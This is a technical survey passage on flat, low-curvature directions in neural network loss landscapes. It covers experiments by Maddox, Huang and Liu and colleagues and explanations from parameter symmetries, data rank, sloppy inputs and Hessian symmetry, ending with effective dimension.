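A short step along a low-curvature direction should barely change a network's outputs. In 2020, Maddox and colleagues tested how far this holds by moving a trained classifier's weights along such directions and running it again. The classifier was small enough for them to compute every eigenvector of its Hessian, with five hidden layers of 20 units and 2,181 weights in all. They had trained it on 1,000 points from the Swiss roll, a standard spiral-shaped dataset in the plane.

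### Long flat steps and short stiff ones

In one experiment, researchers moved a classifier's weights by about 10, half the length of the whole weight vector, along a random combination of the 500 flattest eigenvectors. The classifier gave every point the same label as before. A step of only 0.1 within the three stiffest directions clearly moved the boundary between the classes. To second order, a step of length r along a direction with curvature λ raises the loss by ½λr², so a step 100 times as long raises the loss by the same amount only if the curvature is 10,000 times smaller. The loss also looked constant across the 2,000 flattest directions, rising only after steps much longer than the weight vector itself.

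The second test used a network with about 62,000 weights, trained on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Maddox and colleagues computed only the 200 stiffest eigenvectors and treated all directions perpendicular to them as flat. As they took longer steps in these directions, the network kept its original predictions for more than 99 per cent of both training and test images.

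Labels are a coarse measure, however, because a classifier's scores can change considerably before a different class has the highest score. The steps were also random, and a random direction among about 61,800 has close to the average curvature of the group, so an average step can be harmless even if a few carefully chosen combinations of those directions are not.

### What the linear theorem guarantees

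The theorem of Maddox and colleagues about models that are linear in their weights has a short proof. Let Φ be a table with one row of features for each of n training examples, and let β be the k weights, so that the predictions are Φβ. If n < k, the table has too few rows to constrain every weight, and there are at least k − n independent directions u with Φu = 0. Moving along any of them gives

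Φ(β + u) = Φβ + Φu = Φβ.

The Hessian also has its smallest eigenvalue in these directions. In the paper's Bayesian version, that eigenvalue is slightly above zero because the prior, which makes small weights more probable, adds the same curvature in every direction. The proof also covers generalised linear models such as logistic regression, which pass Φβ through a fixed function.

The theorem guarantees nothing about new inputs, as the example of the straight line with one training point showed. If a new input has features φ, its prediction changes by φ·u, which may not be zero. The theorem therefore does not explain the experimental finding that labels on CIFAR-10 test images stayed stable. A plausible reason is that the test images come from the same collection as the training images and have similar features. Maddox and colleagues concluded that networks along flat directions have little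 diversity because they behave as one function. Later work supports this for outputs on familiar inputs but not for what happens inside the network.

### Following flat directions as they turn

Hessian Null Space Continuation (Huang and colleagues, September 2026) is the method described earlier that follows a curved valley by alternating small steps along flat directions with corrections to the outputs. It compares outputs on a fixed set of inputs called the probe set. If the drift loss still exceeds a set ceiling after the corrections, the method undoes the step, shortens it and recomputes the flat directions. It also recomputes them at regular intervals when no step fails.

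The drift loss has an advantage over the training loss because the original network minimizes it exactly. The training loss usually still has a slight slope at that point, so it can rise along a direction with no curvature. Starting from each of four small recurrent networks, Huang and colleagues took 300 steps along the flat direction in which the training loss rose fastest. The training loss grew roughly tenfold, and the slope contributed 100 to 1,000 times as much per step as the curvature did. When they used the drift loss to define and correct the steps, the training loss stayed within 10 per cent of its starting value.

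The method can also steer towards networks with a chosen property, such as internal activity that differs as much as possible from the original's. It computes the gradient of that property and multiplies the component along each Hessian eigenvector by 1/(1 + λ/μ), where λ is the curvature along that eigenvector and μ is the threshold for flatness. This keeps 99 per cent of a component with curvature μ/100, half of one with curvature μ, and about 1 per cent of one with curvature 100μ. The rescaled gradient can be found by solving a linear equation using only Hessian-vector products, without computing the eigenvectors.

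This filtering protects a network's performance more than correcting its outputs does. When Huang and colleagues removed the filtering, a recurrent network stopped performing its task within a few dozen steps, even though they still corrected its outputs after each one. With the longest steps they tried, twelve rounds of correction per step reduced the final training loss from 6.6 times its original value to 3.6 times, but shortening the steps worked better than adding correction.

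### The same memory task, solved differently

The first application was to the small recurrent networks whose complete spectra appeared in the previous section. These networks remember a signal of either +1 or −1 on each of three channels, so there are eight combinations to store. In the original networks, each combination has its own fixed point, a pattern of internal activity that stays the same until another signal arrives.

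Unsteered walks along flat directions removed these fixed points. Internal activity kept moving between signals, but it stayed within eight separate regions, one for each combination. Most of this movement was in directions that don't affect the output. For example, if an output depends only on the first of two hidden units, the second can vary without changing the output. Accuracy remained above 99.9 per cent in every network that Huang and colleagues sampled from the walks they compared.

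Steered walks changed the internal activity more while moving the weights less. One kind of steering used centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score that compares which inputs two networks represent as similar. The other compared how the networks' internal activity evolves over time. Both produced networks that differed from the original more than independently trained networks usually differ from one another. After another 8,000 steps of ordinary gradient descent, the steered networks had lower loss but had not moved back towards the original.

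All of these networks matched the original almost perfectly on the signals used in training, but they differed when conditions changed. During training, each channel received a signal with probability 0.3 at every time step. When signals became rarer, the network steered towards different dynamics lost accuracy first, because its memory drifted during the long gaps. Signals stronger than those in training harmed only the network from the unsteered walk. The network steered by CKA recovered less well when the researchers disturbed its internal activity directly.

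### Vision transformers

Huang and colleagues then applied the method to a vision transformer with 22 million weights, trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Their probe set was 512 images of places and scenes from a different collection. They held the network's class scores fixed on those images and steered to reduce the highest CKA between any layer of the original network and any layer of the changed one.

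The total weight change was only 1.3 per cent of the weight vector's length. By the end, seven other trained models, and even an untrained transformer, had internal representations more similar to the original network's than the altered network did. The altered network still gave the probe images their original labels, and its accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than one percentage point, although no ImageNet images were used to constrain the walk.

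The large internal change depended on the direction of the walk, and was not simply damage that accuracy barely registered. Adding random noise to the original weights until accuracy fell by the same amount left CKA with the original network above 0.98. This also helps to reconcile the result with the homogeneous classifiers that Maddox and colleagues found. They took random steps and looked only at the outputs, whereas this walk was steered towards unusual combinations of weight changes and the comparison included the internal layers.

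How closely the changed network's outputs matched the original's on other images depended on how the walk was steered. Huang and colleagues tested the CKA walks on ordinary ImageNet photographs and three harder sets, which included artistic renditions and sketches. They measured whether the changed network and the original were right and wrong on the same images, with a score of 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The score was near 0.8 on all four sets. Networks produced by repeating the original's last stage of training with a different random seed generally agreed with it no better.

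A second set of walks, steered to change which images were nearest neighbours in the network's representation, preserved fewer of the original network's predictions. The resulting networks gave the same label as the original for about 85 per cent of ordinary ImageNet photographs but only about 60 per cent of sketches. Larger probe sets improved the match on images outside the set but required proportionally more computation.

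Weight changes that barely alter predictions can also affect how closely a network appears to match the brain. Researchers rank vision models by how well their internal features predict recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys. Huang and colleagues adjusted one 86-million-weight model to raise and lower this score, moving it between 0.618 and 0.719 while the model kept its top prediction on at least 94 per cent of images. By comparison, the scores of the seven models they compared differed by about 0.075 at most. On recording sites and images not used to adjust the model, its score varied by only 0.039, so part of the effect was specific to the data used.

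### Agents with the same reward

The race-track experiment described earlier preserved an estimate of the reward instead of the outputs. Huang and colleagues ran the same kind of walk on two other agents.

One agent simulates a fly that follows an odour to its source in moving air. The original agent flew straight into the odour plume and swept from side to side when it lost the scent. After the walk, the agent tracked the plume's edge smoothly and made fewer sweeps, with no loss of reward. It also coped better with conditions missing from its training. It sometimes reached the source when the odour was sparse or the wind was noisy, which the original never did. When the wind changed direction partway through, it succeeded more than twice as often as the original. But success collapsed under every condition at the twentieth step of the walk, where the reward was no longer preserved.

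In another test, a simulated four-legged robot was rewarded for running forwards. Moving the weights along flat directions changed the timing of its legs but not its average reward. Random weight changes that altered the actions by the same amount cut the reward by more than half. The original robot sometimes stood still for a whole trial. The version moved along flat directions did so less often, but it occasionally reared up too high, which ended the trial early. Choosing between these two versions requires criteria other than the reward.

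### Equal loss does not mean equal predictions

In many studies, researchers track only the average loss along a path through parameter space and treat a constant loss as evidence of constant behaviour. Huang and colleagues tested this assumption on the vision transformer by running three kinds of walk, all with the same steering, on 512 labelled ImageNet images. The first held all 1,000 class scores fixed for each image, the second held each image's loss fixed, and the third held only the average loss fixed. The table gives the share of images that kept their original top prediction at three levels of internal change, measured as the fall in CKA from 1.

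| Held fixed | Number of constraints | CKA down 0.2 | CKA down 0.4 | CKA down 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All class scores | 512,000 | 99.6% | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Loss on each image | 512 | 91.6% | 89.4% | 87.5% |
| Average loss | 1 | 83.1% | 81.1% | 79.3% |

When only the average loss was held fixed, about one in five predictions changed on the images used to compute it. The network can do worse on some images and make up for it on others. Fixing the loss on each image prevents this, but predictions can still change because cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct label. Suppose the correct label has probability 0.40, the runner-up has 0.35 and the rest share 0.25. Moving 0.10 from the rest to the runner-up raises the runner-up's probability to 0.45, which makes the prediction wrong without changing the loss.

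Language models allow even more such changes, since many words can plausibly come next. If the two likeliest words have probabilities 0.31 and 0.30, a tiny change can reverse their order. Swapping the two probabilities raises the loss at that position by only about 0.03 if the first word is correct and lowers it by the same amount if the second is correct, so the effects of many such swaps can nearly cancel in the average loss.

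In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that two models with similar losses can often make different predictions. They copied a language model with about 77 million weights partway through its training and moved the copy's weights in a random direction by one hundred-thousandth of the weight vector's length. They then trained both models for another 200 steps on identical batches of text. Afterwards, the models disagreed on the most likely next token in 35.7 per cent of cases and on 16.2 per cent of answers to multiple-choice questions. When both generated text by always choosing the most likely token, only 0.8 per cent of their texts were identical. Their validation losses remained close, and across all such changes to weights or optimiser memory the difference stayed below 0.06.

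The 35.7 per cent is the share of predictions that differed between two models after each had been trained for 200 more steps. Several of the experiments indicate that this training, rather than the tiny weight change itself, produced nearly all of the difference. The clearest evidence comes from changing only the optimiser, Adam, which keeps running averages of past gradients. Liu and colleagues disturbed these averages and left the weights untouched, so both models made exactly the same predictions at that moment. After 200 steps, their weight updates had diverged about as much as they did after a direct change to the weights.

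A thousand steps after the change, the models' weights differed by about 40 per cent of the length of the weight vector, some 40,000 times the original difference, and the models disagreed on about 27 per cent of top predictions. Making the same change at step 4,000 instead of step 2,000 led to disagreement on only 1 to 1.5 per cent of top predictions after a thousand steps.

The size of the training steps probably accounts for much of that contrast. The learning rate, which scales each step, is almost four times as high at step 2,000 as at step 4,000. Across ten points in training, its correlation with how far the updates eventually diverged was 0.98, compared with 0.64 for the sensitivity score that Liu and colleagues designed. In a separate run, damping the optimiser at selected stages cut the disagreement after 200 steps from 35.7 to 0.83 per cent, but raised the final validation loss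 from 3.92 to 4.03.

The result is good evidence that two models with similar loss can make quite different predictions, but it is weak evidence about flat directions. The initial change was random, and the models then moved apart during training. Both continued training on the same text, which would bring their losses to a similar level whether or not a flat path connected them.

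## Why most directions are flat

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why trained networks have so many flat directions. Each explanation implies roughly how many there should be and what should make them disappear, so researchers can test it by counting flat directions and by changing the network or the data.

### Exact symmetries

The two-weight model had one exact symmetry, and larger networks have many. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the symmetries of common network components.

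A ReLU (rectified linear unit) returns its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying the input by a positive number c therefore multiplies the output by c. If one multiplies all the weights coming into a hidden ReLU by c and divides all its outgoing weights by c, the rest of the network receives the same signal. Since c can vary continuously, each hidden ReLU provides one flat direction.

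Two layers with no nonlinear function between them have many more flat directions. They compute W₂W₁x, and replacing W₁ with MW₁ and W₂ with W₂M⁻¹ leaves the product W₂W₁ unchanged for any invertible matrix M. With h hidden units, M has h² entries that can all vary, so a hidden layer no wider than the input has at least h² flat directions instead of h. Purely linear networks are rare in practice, but low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune language models, has the same structure. LoRA adds a product UV of two narrow matrices to a fixed weight matrix, and if U has r columns, r² directions leave the product unchanged.

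Attention has this freedom twice. A transformer computes the attention between two tokens from the product of a query matrix and a key matrix, so a change in one can cancel a change in the other. The value and output matrices compensate for each other in the same way. Take an attention head of width 64 in a model of width 768. Its four matrices hold 4 × 768 × 64 = 196,608 weights, and the two symmetries provide 2 × 64² = 8,192 flat directions, about 4 per cent. (Many recent language models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position, which removes most of the query–key freedom.)

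Adding the same vector to the last-layer weights of every class shifts all the scores for a given input equally. This doesn't change the softmax output, so a last hidden layer with h units provides h flat directions. Unlike the direction of a rescaling, each of these directions v is the same for all values of the weights. The slope of the loss along v is zero everywhere, and differentiating it shows that the Hessian H satisfies Hv = 0 everywhere, not only at a minimum. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning: The Origin of Symmetry and Its Breaking*, proves this for cross-entropy loss whatever the rest of the network looks like.

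Two hidden units in the same layer can also swap all their incoming and outgoing weights without changing the function. This symmetry creates no flat direction, because a swap can't be made arbitrarily small. Halfway between the two arrangements, both units would have the average of the two sets of weights, and the network would generally compute a different function. A layer with ten units has 10! = 3,628,800 equivalent arrangements, but they are separate points in parameter space.

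Duplicated units do create flat directions. If two units both compute σ(w·x), where σ is the activation function, and their outgoing weights are a₁ and a₂, the next layer receives (a₁ + a₂)σ(w·x). Raising a₁ and lowering a₂ by the same amount changes nothing, however far one goes. A unit whose outgoing weights are all zero gives even more freedom, because its incoming weights then have no effect. With one such spare unit, two other units, A and B, can change places without altering the output at any point along the way:

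1. Move the spare unit's incoming weights to match A's, then transfer A's outgoing weights to it. A is now spare.
2. Move A's incoming weights to match B's, then transfer B's outgoing weights to A. B is now spare.
3. Move B's incoming weights to match those of the original spare unit, then transfer that unit's outgoing weights to B.

As Zhao and colleagues report, Şimşek and colleagues proved in 2021 that adding one unit to each layer joins all the rearranged copies of a minimal tanh network into a single connected set.

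In 2025, Flavio Martinelli, Berfin Şimşek and colleagues described a related structure in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*. Along such a channel, the incoming weights of two units approach each other while their outgoing weights grow without limit in opposite directions. If the outgoing weights are 1/ε and −1/ε and the incoming weights are w + εv and w, the pair contributes

[σ((w + εv)·x) − σ(w·x)] / ε,

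which tends to (v·x)σ′(w·x) as ε shrinks. The loss keeps falling along the channel, but ever more slowly. Moving the outgoing weights from ±100 to ±200 changes the output by only about 0.0025 times (v·x)²σ″(w·x). Training can therefore seem to have stopped at a flat minimum while the weights are still drifting outwards. These directions are nearly flat without being symmetries.

In ReLU networks, exact symmetries are too few to explain most of the flat directions. A hidden layer with h units has h rescalings, but there are h² weights between two such layers. Kühn and Rosenow trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with 410,880 weights. It has 256 rescalings, one for each hidden unit, and 128 softmax shifts, one for each unit in the last hidden layer. Together these make up less than 0.1 per cent of all directions.

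### More weights than data

A small training set leaves directions flat because it imposes fewer conditions than there are weights. The Gauss-Newton matrix G has zero curvature along v if Jᵢv = 0 for every example i. With n examples and C outputs, this gives nC linear equations for the p entries of v. If p is larger than nC, at least p − nC independent directions satisfy all of them, so G has at most nC non-zero eigenvalues. With softmax, adding the same constant to every logit leaves the predictions unchanged, so each example imposes only C − 1 conditions.

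The Swiss-roll classifier of Maddox and colleagues has 2,181 weights and 1,000 training points in two classes, so at least 1,181 directions must be flat. That is a little over half of the roughly 2,000 directions across which the loss looked constant. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, the bound guarantees no flat directions, because 50,000 images with nine conditions each give 450,000 equations for 410,880 weights. For a language model with a billion weights and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the bound becomes useless after only about 20,000 tokens of text, which give as many equations as there are weights.

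Sagun and colleagues used the bound in 2017 to explain some of the zero eigenvalues they had found. Arjevani objects that the cluster of eigenvalues near zero persists when examples far outnumber weights, and even for the expected loss, which averages over the whole data distribution. In one of Arjevani's examples, a network with 18 weights separates two overlapping clouds of points. At one family of optimal weights, 12 of the 18 Hessian eigenvalues are exactly zero, although the loss averages over infinitely many points.

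A version of the network without biases has 12 weights and 8 zero eigenvalues, each with an identifiable cause. Four come from rescalings and two from softmax shifts. The other two each come from a single weight that carries a signal to a ReLU only when that ReLU is off. Exact symmetries explain most of the flat directions in a network this small, but their share shrinks as the layers get wider.

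The bound applies only to G, so it does not account for the large Hessian null spaces that Arjevani also finds where the residual term is not negligible. It also depends only on the number of examples, so it cannot explain why Bauer and colleagues found fewer very soft directions after they shuffled the labels.

### Inputs with few strong directions

Directions can also be nearly flat because some combinations of input features hardly vary. In linear regression with an output w·x and halved squared error, the Hessian is the average of xxᵀ over the examples, known as the input correlation matrix. The curvature along a unit vector v is then the average of (v·x)². Suppose two neighbouring pixels have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99. The curvature is 1.99 along the direction that raises both of their weights equally, and 0.01 along the direction that raises one and lowers the other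 by the same amount. More data of the same kind would not change these values, so the main objection to the rank bound does not apply to this explanation.

The pattern first attracted attention in systems biology. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025), in *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, recount how biologists modelled gene and protein regulation using large systems of differential equations with many unknown rate constants. These constants could vary by orders of magnitude with little effect on the fit to experiments, and often with little effect on predictions for new conditions, such as untested drug regimens. Researchers call such models sloppy. The eigenvalues of a sloppy model's Fisher information matrix typically decay geometrically, so each is a roughly constant fraction of the one before. They are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, which corresponds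 to the 1/λ density that Bauer and colleagues found in the tail of an image classifier's spectrum.

In systems biology models, most directions are flat because the models have limited flexibility. A simple case is a smooth function of one input x between −1 and 1, written as a power series. If the coefficient of xᵏ is at most about 2⁻ᵏ, the x¹⁰ term can contribute only about a thousandth as much as the constant term can. Changing the weights in combinations that affect only high powers therefore barely changes any prediction. Mao and colleagues describe the set of possible predictions as a hyper-ribbon, which is long in a few directions and becomes thinner by a constant factor in each further one.

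That argument does not apply to deep networks, which are flexible enough to fit even random labels. Mao and colleagues therefore looked for the cause in the data. They computed input correlation matrices for the pixels of CIFAR-10 images, numerical representations of short text sequences, and one-second recordings of birds. In all three, the eigenvalues covered a huge range and were spread almost evenly on a logarithmic scale.

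They then analyzed how such inputs shape training, using linear regression with gradient descent. If the learning rate is α, each step multiplies the error along the i-th eigenvector by 1 − αλᵢ, where λᵢ is that eigenvector's eigenvalue. Suppose λᵢ = e^(−0.5(i−1)) and α is close to 1. The 11th eigenvalue is about 0.0067, and halving the error along its eigenvector takes about 100 steps. The 21st is about 0.000045, and halving the error takes about 15,000 steps. Training ten times as long therefore substantially reduces the error along only four or five more directions, and the predictions stay close to a low-dimensional path.

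The initial weights also affect how widely training paths spread. Different runs start from different random predictions, and these differences last longest in the slow directions. Small initial weights therefore keep the paths of many runs close to the same few dimensions, while large ones spread them out. The paths of real networks also stay close to a few dimensions. Mao and colleagues set out to explain earlier experiments on CIFAR-10 networks with 0.6 to 50 million weights and many architectures and training methods. In those experiments, fifty dimensions captured 98 per cent of the structure in the distances between the networks' predictions during training. Linear models trained directly on the pixels followed similar paths.

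The proofs cover linear models and kernel machines (which are linear in a fixed set of nonlinear features), and they describe paths in the space of predictions, not the Hessian. They are relevant to flat directions because, in a linear model, the same eigenvalues determine both the speed of learning and the curvature. This connection is only approximate in deep networks. Sloppy inputs cannot fully explain the flatness, because a flat bulk appears even when the inputs vary equally in every direction.

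### From a linear network to a ReLU network

Kühn and Rosenow demonstrate this with a network that has 20 inputs, 20 hidden units and 3 outputs, for a total of 460 weights. Its inputs are Gaussian noise with the same variance in every direction, and the loss is an exact average over that noise, so neither weak inputs nor a shortage of data can make any direction flat. The labels come from a "teacher" network with identical weights, so the fit is perfect and the Hessian equals G.

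Without an activation function, the network computes a 3-by-20 matrix, so 60 numbers determine its function. Its Hessian has 60 positive eigenvalues and 400 that are zero. Kühn and Rosenow then introduce the nonlinearity gradually, with hidden units that return their input z if it is positive and (1 − ε)z if it is negative. At ε = 0 the network is linear, and at ε = 1 it is an ordinary ReLU network.

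The 20 rescalings stay exactly flat as ε changes. The transformations that mix different hidden units stop being symmetries as soon as ε is above zero, and their eigenvalues grow in proportion to ε². This is because the curvature along v is the average of ‖Jv‖², and for a symmetry v of the linear network, Jv is zero at ε = 0 and roughly proportional to ε nearby. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore makes the curvature along v a hundred times smaller.

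Almost all of these eigenvalues followed the square law up to ε = 1. The ReLU network had 63 large eigenvalues, 377 small ones and 20 zeros. The three extra large eigenvalues arise because ReLU outputs are never negative, which gives the gradient of each network output a non-zero average.

Since ε = 1 is not a small number, the square law by itself does not explain why the 377 eigenvalues are still small at that point. A formula from the same paper helps. The hidden unit's output can be written as (1 − ε/2)z + (ε/2)|z|. Because the noise makes x and −x equally likely, the cross-terms average out, and

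G = (1 − ε/2)² G_lin + (ε/2)² G_abs,

where G_lin belongs to the linear network and G_abs to one whose hidden units return |z|. At ε = 1 both coefficients are ¼. The two matrices also have the same trace, because replacing z with |z| changes only the signs of entries in the Jacobian. But G_lin puts its whole trace into 60 directions, and in the other 400 only G_abs contributes. It follows that the 400 lowest eigenvalues of the ReLU network add up to no more than the 60 highest, so their average is at most 60/400, or 15 per cent, of the average of the highest. For N inputs, N hidden units and C outputs, this limit is C/N. With three outputs and a width of 1,000, it is only 0.3 per cent. The bulk is low because a similar amount of curvature is spread over many more directions.

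The ReLU network's directions also match those of the linear network. Kühn and Rosenow measured how much of each ReLU eigenvector's squared length lies in the linear network's 400 flat directions. For a random vector, the average share is 400/460, or 0.87. The share was close to 1 for eigenvectors with small eigenvalues and close to 0 for 60 of those with large ones. The match was less exact with a second hidden layer. The share was about 0.2 for the stiffest directions, and most eigenvalues departed from the square law before ε reached 1.

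The same approach works when something other than the activation function breaks the symmetry. Kühn and Rosenow analysed a small linear network that slides an 11-weight filter along its input. If the input wraps around at the ends, the network has 11 symmetry directions. Without the wrapping, only one exact symmetry remains, but the 11 flattest eigenvectors still lie almost entirely in the space spanned by the original 11 directions.

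### Counting directions in a CIFAR-10 classifier

The larger test was the CIFAR-10 classifier with 410,880 weights. It has 3,072 inputs, two hidden layers of 128 units each and ten outputs. Kühn and Rosenow first whitened the images, which means that they rescaled the strongest directions in the pixel data to equal variance. They did this for 100 directions, which hold 90 per cent of the variance, and left the other 2,972 much weaker. After training, they copied the weights into a linear comparison model without hidden nonlinearities and set the weak input directions to zero. This model has 100 effective inputs and, because of the softmax shift, nine effective outputs, so it has 900 stiff directions. They sorted its directions as follows:

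| Cause | Directions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetries of the linear model | 383,232 | 93.3% |
| Weak input variance | 26,748 | 6.5% |
| Stiff directions | 900 | 0.2% |
| Total | 410,880 | 100% |

Of the 383,232 symmetries, 350,336 are changes to the first layer that the later layers discard, because only nine combinations of the 128 first-layer units affect the linear model's predictions. Invertible matrices between layers provide another 32,768, and the softmax shift provides the remaining 128.

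In the comparison model, 353,668 directions, or 86 per cent of the total, are flat for both reasons, so the division between the first two rows depends on which cause one counts first. A change to the first-layer weights is flat if it acts only on the 2,972 weak inputs, and there are 2,972 × 128 = 380,416 such directions. Counting these first would leave only 29,564 for the symmetries. The table attributes fourteen times as many directions to symmetry as to the data because it counts symmetry first, so that ratio does not measure their relative importance.

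These figures describe the linear model. For the actual ReLU network, Kühn and Rosenow could compute only the 5,000 largest eigenvalues. Apart from nine outliers, the leading 900 eigenvectors lay almost entirely within the linear model's stiff directions. A random vector would have only 0.2 per cent of its squared length in those directions, so the linear model evidently predicts the stiff directions well.

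The evidence about the bulk is weaker. The predicted flat space takes up 99.8 per cent of all dimensions, so almost any vector lies mostly within it, and the curvature along the remaining 405,880 eigenvectors is unknown. When the images kept their original variances, the spectrum had no visible break at the 900th eigenvalue. The classifier also labelled only 53 per cent of the test images correctly, which is normal for a plain fully connected network on CIFAR-10 but far below the accuracy of convolutional networks.

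### Symmetric reference networks

Arjevani also treats real spectra as departures from a more symmetric case, but looks for the symmetry in the Hessian instead of in the weights. The sum of the products of all pairs of coordinates, v₁v₂ + v₁v₃ + …, is a simple example. Its Hessian has zeros on the diagonal and ones everywhere else. Exchanging any two coordinates leaves this matrix the same, even at a point v whose coordinates are all different. For n coordinates, that symmetry forces n − 1 eigenvalues to be equal. They are −1, and the remaining one is n − 1.

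In a neural network, such a symmetry can come from the network and the data together. If two input coordinates are interchangeable in the data and the network at its current weights responds to them in the same way, swapping the corresponding changes to the first-layer weights leaves the Hessian the same. Practical networks rarely have exact symmetries like this, so Arjevani alters the set-up slightly to create one, for instance by removing some biases or making the centres of the data clusters perpendicular. In the altered set-up, the Hessian has groups of equal eigenvalues, including a large group of zeros. Returning to the original set-up splits some of these groups into clusters of slightly different eigenvalues.

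For the 18-weight network, removing the two biases of the last layer leaves ten zero eigenvalues and three pairs of equal eigenvalues. Restoring the biases splits two of the pairs. The highest pair becomes the two isolated eigenvalues that Sagun, Bottou and LeCun saw in 2016. With k clouds of points, a group of k − 1 equal eigenvalues splits into k − 1 outliers, which explains why the number of outliers increases with the number of classes. The network in that analysis has 8k² weights, but for the optimal weights considered, only 2k − 1 eigenvalues do not approach zero as k grows.

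Arjevani proposes this account partly as an alternative to random-matrix models, which treat the Hessian, or part of it, as a matrix with random entries. In high dimensions the eigenvalues of such a matrix spread into a smooth band, and adding a few large components produces outliers. The result broadly resembles measured spectra, but the mathematics generally requires very many dimensions, and the same pattern appears in networks with only 18 weights. Randomness is also an assumption of these models, so they don't explain what determines the spectrum of a particular trained network. Explanations that tie the number of outliers to the number of outputs also fail for a regression task that Arjevani studied, where a single-output network has more outliers when it has more inputs. These are good reasons to doubt that randomness causes the flatness, though random matrices may still approximate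 the spectra of large networks.

Most directions can be flat before training begins. Arjevani proves that a three-layer network with random initial weights has nearly all of its Hessian eigenvalues close to zero on the two-cloud task, once its hidden layers are wide enough. The proof averages the Hessian over the random weights. This average has a symmetry that makes at least (h − 1)² of its eigenvalues equal, where h is the width of the hidden layers, and the size of these eigenvalues shrinks at least as fast as 1/h.

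### Where the two symmetry accounts meet

Both accounts start with a simpler system whose flat directions are exact and treat the real network as a perturbation of it. They overlap most clearly in networks whose ReLUs are always on. Suppose all the weights and biases of the second hidden layer are positive. The first layer's outputs are never negative, so every ReLU in the second layer receives a positive input and passes it on unchanged. The second layer and the output layer then act as two consecutive linear layers, so a change to the second layer is exactly flat if the output layer maps its effect to zero.

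Arjevani proves a lower bound on the number of flat directions this creates, for any data and any loss. With 100 inputs, 100 units in each hidden layer and one output, the network has 20,301 weights, and G has at least 10,200 zero eigenvalues. Only 200 of them come from rescalings. The Hessian has at least 9,900 zero eigenvalues, even far from a minimum. Arjevani classes most of these directions as separate from the network's symmetries, whereas Kühn and Rosenow count directions of the same kind among the symmetries of a linear network, but this is mostly a difference in terminology.

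More importantly, Kühn and Rosenow change the activation function, whereas Arjevani keeps the ReLUs and changes the data or the biases. Kühn and Rosenow's account mainly concerns the bulk near zero, while Arjevani's also explains the outliers and the clusters between them and the bulk. But Arjevani's exact results apply only to simple data, such as Gaussian clouds, and to specified sets of weights. For a network trained on handwritten digits, Arjevani finds only approximate symmetries between the classes, which emerge in the hidden layers. The two accounts are compatible because a network can be nearly linear and also be trained on nearly symmetric data.

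### How far the explanations reach transformers

In a large language model, exact symmetries cover at most a few per cent of the attention weights, and the rank bound accounts for no flat directions. The main remaining candidate explanations are weak inputs and approximate symmetries, but there is little evidence for approximate symmetries in trained transformers. Kühn and Rosenow expect their mechanism to apply to the fully connected blocks of transformers but did not test it there.

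These blocks often use a smooth activation function such as GELU instead of ReLU. When Arjevani made that replacement in the always-on network, the large exact null space disappeared, and only the zeros from the softmax shift were still guaranteed. The directions that are no longer exactly flat may still be nearly flat, since GELU is almost linear for large positive inputs.

Arjevani's one transformer example is a single attention head that must infer from the prompt whether to add 1 to a number or subtract 1 from it. The head has three adjustable vectors of length h, for the query, key and value. At one optimal setting, 3h − 3 of the 3h eigenvalues are zero. Of the corresponding directions, 2h are flat to second order because the query and key vectors are both zero at this setting. Attention depends on their product, so changing only one of them has no effect, and changing both by a small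 amount t has an effect proportional to t². The other h − 3 directions are flat because the encoded tokens span only three directions. A trained transformer that uses attention to pick out particular tokens has non-zero queries and keys, so the 2h directions would not be flat for this reason.

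## Counting the directions that the data determine

The number of stiff directions depends on the threshold, as in the recurrent networks of Huang and colleagues. Statisticians have long had counts that need no sharp cut-off. These counts agree on simple models, but they can differ by a factor of thousands on spectra like those of large networks.

### Effective dimension

David MacKay applied the best-known of these counts, effective dimension, to neural networks in 1992. Maddox and colleagues trace it back to work on curve fitting in the 1970s. If λᵢ is the i-th eigenvalue of the Hessian and z a positive constant, the effective dimension is

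N(z) = Σᵢ λᵢ / (λᵢ + z).

An eigenvalue much larger than z adds almost 1 to the sum, an eigenvalue equal to z adds ½, and a much smaller one adds almost nothing.

The formula for effective dimension comes from Bayesian statistics. The prior is a probability distribution over the weights before any data arrive, and the data update it to a posterior. Suppose the prior is Gaussian with variance 1/z in every direction, and the loss is the negative log-probability of the data, summed over the examples. In a linear model, the posterior variance along the i-th eigenvector is 1/(λᵢ + z). The data therefore remove a fraction λᵢ/(λᵢ + z) of the prior variance, and effective dimension is the sum of these fractions. Directions that the data do not constrain (λᵢ = 0) keep their full prior variance and add nothing to the sum.

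The made-up spectrum has 100 eigenvalues of 10 and a million of 0.00001. With z = 1, the large eigenvalues add 91 and the tiny ones 10, for a total of about 101. With z = 0.1, the large ones add 99 and the tiny ones add 0.0001 each, or 100 together, for a total of about 199. In practice, Maddox and colleagues compute only the leading eigenvalues, on the grounds that the rest contribute little. Here, that would miss about a tenth of the total at z = 1 and half of it at z = 0.1.

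The constant z therefore acts much like a threshold. The prior fixes z in principle, but the count also depends on the amount of data. Ten times as many examples make each eigenvalue of the summed loss about ten times larger, which has the same effect on the count as dividing z by ten. Negative eigenvalues can also distort the count. With z = 0.01, a single eigenvalue of −0.009 subtracts 9 from the sum. The Gauss-Newton matrix is the safer choice because it has no negative eigenvalues.

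A low effective dimension is not the same as a flat minimum. The comparison network of the first section, with the same trace spread evenly over all its directions, is flatter in its worst direction, but at z = 1 its effective dimension is about 1,009, ten times as high. Effective dimension is low when a few directions hold most of the curvature. (Its link to test error and double descent belongs to the next section.)

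### Where second derivatives are not enough

Consider the two-weight model f(x) = w₁w₂x again, with input 1 but with the label 0 instead of 1. Without the factor ½, its loss is w₁²w₂². The second derivatives are 2w₂², 2w₁² and 4w₁w₂, which all vanish at the origin. The effective dimension there is therefore zero for every z, even though the data do constrain the weights. The model fits perfectly only on the two axes, where at least one weight is zero, and almost every point near the origin has a positive loss.

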